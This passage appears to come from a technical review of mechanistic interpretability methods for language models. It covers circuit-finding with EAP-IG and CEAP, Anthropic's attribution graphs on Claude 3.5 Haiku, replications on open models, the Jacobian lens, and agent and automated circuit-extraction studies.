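New prompts yield a different circuit partly because the search is imprecise. EAP-IG moves the input gradually from the corrupted prompt to the clean one and averages the gradients along the way. Suppose an activation rises by 9 in the first of two steps and by 1 in the second, with gradients of 1 and 3. EAP-IG weights the two gradients equally, so it multiplies the total change by the average gradient and estimates an effect of 10 × 2 = 20. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, weights each gradient by the change in activation during that step, which gives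 9 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 12. Circuits that CEAP found from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much as those found by EAP-IG.

In GPT-2 small, the prompts for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups of sentence templates, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, so averaging over more prompts would only blend those circuits. A circuit found with one template therefore needs testing on others, although little overlap does not prove that the mechanisms differ.

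Retraining the network can change the circuit too. He et al. examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m that differed only in their random seed. All ten models were 91–99% accurate on the IOI task. With a success threshold of 90%, a single head was enough to account for the answer in two models, while four models needed two heads and three needed three. In the remaining model no pair was enough, and the smallest sufficient set they found had five heads. The number of heads needed also changed during training. In one run, the best single head's success rate fell from 93% to 29% while the model's accuracy stayed above 94%. An explanation that names particular heads therefore applies to one set of weights, and a claim about how "the architecture" solves the task needs evidence from several training runs.

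| Control | Error it can detect |
|---|---|
| Correction for the number of tests | Chance patterns among many comparisons |
| The same analysis on random networks | A result that does not depend on training |
| A compiled network | A method that misses a program we know |
| A network trained to follow an algorithm | A method that selects components the algorithm does not use |
| A score that penalises overshooting | A circuit that beats the model instead of matching it |
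| A confidence sequence or certificate | A claim that rests on too few trials or a lucky stopping point |
| New samples and new wording | A circuit specific to the prompts that produced it |
| Several training runs | A general claim that holds for only one network |

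## Testing explanations of large language models

Researchers seldom combine interchange interventions, causal scrubbing, a search for rival explanations and random-network controls in one study of a large language model, partly because these models have so many components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs. Llama-70B has 5,120 heads and about 13 million pairs, so ablating every pair to look for backup heads would take more than a thousand times as many experiments, each on a model about 600 times as large. Many features are also spread across neurons and heads, and nobody has a complete high-level algorithm that describes what a language model does with ordinary text.

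Anthropic works around these obstacles by explaining a model's response to one prompt at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which produces an attribution graph. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from October 2024.

### Building an attribution graph

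1. Train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks from features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one.
2. Substitute these features for the MLP blocks. The result is the replacement model, which keeps the original attention heads.
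3. Run the original model on one prompt. At each layer and token, add an error term equal to whatever the features failed to reproduce, and hold the attention patterns at their values from this run.
4. Draw a graph with a node for each active feature, token embedding, error term and likely output. A connection's weight is the direct effect of one node on another.
5. Remove the nodes and connections that have the least influence on the output.
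6. Sort the remaining features by hand into named groups, called supernodes.

After the third step, the output of the MLP block in layer ℓ is

y_ℓ = D₁a₁ + D₂a₂ + … + D_ℓa_ℓ + e_ℓ

Here a₁ holds the activations of the features that read from layer 1, D₁ holds the weights they use to write to layer ℓ, and e_ℓ is the error term. With the attention patterns fixed, each feature's input is a sum. For example, if a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 4 from "Texas" features, 3 from "capital" features and 1 from an error term, its input is 8, and half of that comes from the "Texas" features.

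The error terms make the corrected model's output identical to the original's on that prompt, even if the features perform badly, so this match is not evidence for the graph. Error terms also have no incoming connections, so the graph cannot trace an effect back past an error term.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state and then its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that promotes the names of capitals. Both pathways lead to features that promote "Austin".

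Lindsey and colleagues tested these stages in the original model by setting each group's activations to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the group that promotes capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the group that promotes capitals but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited the group that promotes capitals, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

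They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the matching features for California. If the answer depends on an intermediate "Texas" step, replacing the Texas features with the California ones while the model processes the Dallas prompt should change the answer to "Sacramento", and it did. This is good evidence that the model uses the Texas features, because the swap produced the one state capital out of fifty that the explanation predicted.

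The Oakland prompt's own answer is also "Sacramento", however, so the swap alone doesn't show that the model looked up California's capital. The swapped features might already have carried "Sacramento". He and Wu's three-answer design would distinguish these explanations by using a donor prompt that asks, for example, for the largest city in the state containing Oakland. The donor's answer would be Los Angeles and the base's Austin, so the model should say "Sacramento" only if it combines California with the request for a capital. The inhibition results already suggest that the model combines the state with the request. If the Texas features had carried "Austin", inhibiting the group that promotes capitals should have left that answer in place.

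The graph also contains direct positive connections from the Dallas features to the Austin features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps and uses a shortcut at the same time. The swap doesn't measure how much each route contributes. To find out, a researcher could replace the Dallas features with Oakland's while holding the Texas features at their original values. Any rise in the probability of "Sacramento" would have to come from a route that bypasses the Texas features.

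Two details of the method make such experiments weaker than ordinary interchange interventions. A feature can write to many layers, so the researchers fix the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer to avoid counting its effect twice. Up to that layer, one feature's direct effect on another matches the graph almost automatically. Ameisen and colleagues say that such effects come "for free" and that the real test is what happens after that layer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

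An interchange intervention uses activations that a real input produced, but these swaps often need much larger ones. To make Haiku give synonyms instead of antonyms, for example, the researchers had to inject synonym features at six times their activation in the donor prompt. Replacing Texas with a place that is not a US state also required a stronger intervention. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, which would explain why the swaps need extra strength, but they call their choice of strengths ad hoc.

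### Adding 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph contains parallel pathways that meet near the output. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. Another works out the last digit. Its features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair, which leads to features for sums ending in 5. Together the pathways give 95.

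There is a mathematical reason to expect a stage between the two numbers and their sum. Before its threshold, a feature's input is one contribution from each number, f(x, y) = u(x) + v(y). It follows that

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" would need both terms on the left to be positive. At least one term on the right would then be positive too, so the feature would wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore can't get from separate number features to a general sum feature in one step. It needs some intermediate result, but this argument doesn't show that the result has to be the pair of last digits.

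Ameisen and colleagues tested the pathways by inhibition. When they inhibited "ends in 6", the last-digit pathway weakened and the size pathway stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the right last digit for 9 + 9. By the same logic, inhibiting "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact numbers. The experiments support the claim that the two pathways are separate, but the explanation does not reliably predict which wrong answer the model will give.

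A test in an unrelated context is more convincing. The feature for 6 and 9 is also active when Haiku completes the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit of a sum.

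When the researchers asked Haiku how it had reached 95, its answer described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before, with no sign of the schoolbook method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to describe arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic by a separate process. Haiku's explanation matches the graph on adding 6 and 9, and differs only on the carrying and the tens. Because the graph has error terms, it is weak evidence that a carrying step is absent, but the size pathway is positive evidence that the model does something its explanation omits.

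### How often the method works, and how well the models match

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They describe the published cases as successes and a biased sample. These cases can establish that a mechanism exists, but not that it is typical.

Ameisen and colleagues measured the match between the models in several ways, mostly on an 18-layer research model.

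| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Replacement model's top next token is the same as the original's | About 50% of prompts |
| Error in reproducing the MLP outputs | 11.5% (21.7% for Haiku) |
| Rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of ablating it | 0.72 |
| Similarity in direction between the effects of the same disturbance on both models, one layer later (1 is identical) | About 0.8 |

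The first figure comes from prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it excludes easy cases. It is also the only one of the four that measures the replacement model's answers without error terms. The last figure falls as the effects pass through more layers, and the effects diverge even more in size than in direction. Claims that one feature affects the next therefore have better support than claims about long chains.

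A more basic failure is that the method can't explain why a head attends where it does, because it holds the attention patterns fixed. For example, Haiku correctly chooses option B, 1945, when asked which year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but doesn't show how the model identified that option.

### Where the researcher's judgement enters

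Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic ways of grouping features, but found none that covered all the groupings they needed. They group features by whichever shared property matters for the claim and leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense. This is a reasonable way to propose an explanation, but it needs the following checks before it can serve as evidence for one.

| Decision | Possible error | Check |
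|---|---|---|
| Choosing the prompt | The mechanism is unusual | Repeat the swap on many similar prompts |
| Pruning the graph | A small but necessary step disappears | Run the model with only the remaining features |
| Naming a feature | The name fits the examples but not other inputs | Record its activation on every input in the domain |
| Grouping features | The groups fit the expected story | Fix the groups before intervening, and compare them with random groups |
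| Choosing the strength and layer of an intervention | A search finds some setting that works | Run the same search on random features |

To study addition, Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature's activation for all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The plots showed that they had misnamed many features when they relied on examples of text alone. For example, they had taken the feature for 6 and 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5. No such complete plot exists for concepts like a harmful request.

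Pruning a graph lowers its completeness score, which is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features in the graph rather than from error terms or discarded nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.70. The simplified diagrams leave out still more, including necessary but uninteresting features, such as ones that mark a prompt as mathematical. Ameisen and colleagues therefore deliberately did not test whether the features in the diagrams are enough to produce the behaviour.

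Lindsey and colleagues fixed the groups and their names before measuring the effects of interventions, which gives some protection against choosing groups to fit the results, although they did not formally preregister their hypotheses. The intervention settings have less protection, because the researchers typically tried a range of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. This makes a comparison with random features particularly important.

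### Replications on open models

Other researchers could not run these checks on Haiku, because its weights are not public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that builds attribution graphs for open models. Neuronpedia, a website that displays the graphs, has since published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes a library that also trains the transcoders. Its transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B account for 70–80% of the variation they are meant to reproduce, and their graphs have a completeness of about 0.95.

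Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, added two of the missing checks by using many prompts and random controls. They studied the Dallas question in Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. Instead of grouping features by hand, they had a language model write four or five related prompts, recorded where each feature was active, and grouped the features by fixed rules. Their Dallas graph had 458 features in eight groups and a completeness of 0.83, compared with 0.70 for a hand-made version with 21 features in five groups.

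They then tried to change the answer for one state into the answer for another, for every ordered pair of the 50 states. They developed the rules on these questions and applied them unchanged to three other types of question. The control used equal numbers of features from the same layers, drawn at random from outside the relevant groups.

| Question | Swaps | Success with labelled groups | Success with random features |
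|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a picture's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Birardi and Paulo counted a swap as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, and when a swap failed they searched for a better strength. The random features had a similar advantage, with three random sets and the same search, so trying many settings does not explain the gap between the columns. Choosing the most influential features without regard to their labels succeeded in only 4.2% of the state swaps, so the labels do identify features with the expected effects.

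This is weaker evidence for the two steps, because the seven combinations draw on features for the city, the state and the capital. Boosting features for "Sacramento" until the model says "Sacramento" doesn't test whether it normally reaches that answer through California. Swapping the state features alone would test that, but the 72.8% figure doesn't separate those swaps from the other combinations.

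The automatic groups worked about as well as the hand-made ones. With Austin as the target, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of 49 states and the hand-made groups for 38. In both cases, the automatic method produced the groups for the original state, because a hand-made graph existed only for Dallas.

Some replacement models match their originals much more often than 50% of the time. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted the same next token 98.7% of the time. The study used its own prompts, so this figure isn't comparable with the 50% from Ameisen and colleagues' harder set. The paper concludes that a poor replacement can't explain why one type of circuit is missing at that size. That conclusion is too strong, because a replacement can predict the same token by a different mechanism.

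### A shared workspace for intermediate results

An attribution graph covers one prompt. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that language models keep a small set of intermediate results in a common format that many later computations can read. They compare this to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain broadcasts a small selection of its information to many specialised processes.

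Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ changes the final layer, at the same token or later ones. It averages this effect over many token positions in 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and converting the result to token scores the way the model's last step does gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the output.

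Gurnee and colleagues report that the model can put these representations into words, maintain them when instructed, reason with them and use them for different tasks, and that the representations make up only a small part of its processing. The lens selects representations by their tendency to become words, so the first property follows from how they were selected, but the experiments could have contradicted the other four. When the researchers suppressed the representations, the model still wrote fluently but performed poorly on more complex internal reasoning.

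That result shows that the reasoning depends on these representations, but not whether later parts of the model compute with them or only pass them on. He and Wu, who cite this work, developed their three-answer design to find out, but note that a large pretrained model leaves other routes open. Gurnee and colleagues can exchange two words' values within an activation without changing the rest of it, the kind of swap such a test would need. But the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers.

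### Agents that propose and test explanations

Reading one attribution graph takes a trained person an hour or two, so researchers would like language models to do more of it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* presents HyVE, an agent that explains a circuit one component at a time. For each one, it examines the activations, proposes what the component does, writes code for an intervention and checks whether the result supports the proposal. If not, it tries again.

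The test set consists of 84 InterpBench networks with 163 components whose roles follow from known programs. The agent receives the circuit, so it has only to explain the components, not find them. The researchers ran it with four language models:

| Language model | Components given the right type of role | Quality of role descriptions (0 to 1) | Tasks identified | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
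| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because there are only five types of role and 72 of the 163 components share the same type. Always choosing that type would score 44%. Describing what a component does in its particular task is harder, and no model averaged much better than "partially correct". The agent can also identify the task without understanding the circuit, because it is given examples of the task's inputs and outputs.

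The stronger models usually proposed roles that fitted their observations. More of the failures came later, from incomplete test plans, code that did not run, and proposals the agent never settled. These failures matter because the same agent proposes the explanation, designs the test and judges the result. Without a known answer, it is hard to recognise when a plausible proposal has been poorly tested.

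The agent explained a published circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinarily trained model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 it described 8 of the 10 components correctly, and with GPT-5.4 it described 6 correctly and 3 partially. The result is encouraging, but memorisation of the published description could account for some of it. A better test would use a circuit that nobody has described and score the agent's explanation by how well it predicts the effects of new interventions.

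### Extracting hierarchical circuits automatically

Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, aim to automate the whole process in models from GPT-2 to Llama-70B. They learn features for each model, connect them in an attribution graph and merge strongly connected features into supernodes, which they then merge into larger ones. A second network predicts which supernodes belong to the circuit, so the search can skip the rest. This network is trained on circuits that people labelled or that exhaustive searches found in small models, so its predictions for a 70-billion-parameter model depend on the assumption that circuits in large models resemble those in small ones.

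The method greatly reduces the number of combinations to consider. "Hierarchical" here describes how features are grouped. Two features can belong to the same supernode because they are strongly connected, even if one computes an intermediate result that the other uses. The levels therefore need not correspond to stages of an algorithm.

Uddin and colleagues validate a circuit in two ways. They remove features one at a time and keep those whose removal makes performance worse, which can miss backup features that matter only when others are removed. They also divide the circuit's accuracy by the full model's and accept a ratio above 0.9. On modular arithmetic, circuits of 49 to 347 features preserved 91% of the model's performance. But a poor circuit can have a high ratio when the model performs only a little better than chance. If a model answers 60% of two-choice questions correctly, a circuit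 that guesses has a ratio of 50/60, or 0.83. The ratio also ignores whether the circuit and the model get the same questions right.

The researchers acknowledge several of the limitations. The features leave 15–20% of the variation unexplained, the circuits omit attention heads, and the validation is partly circular because it repeats the kind of ablation used to select the circuit. The reported range for how well circuits transfer between models is also inconsistent, at 0.38 to 0.82 in the abstract and 52% to 82% in the introduction.

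Neither test shows what any supernode computes. To show that, Uddin and colleagues would need interchange interventions on named variables. Modular arithmetic would be a good place to start, because work on small networks that add modulo 113 has already produced specific algorithms to look for.
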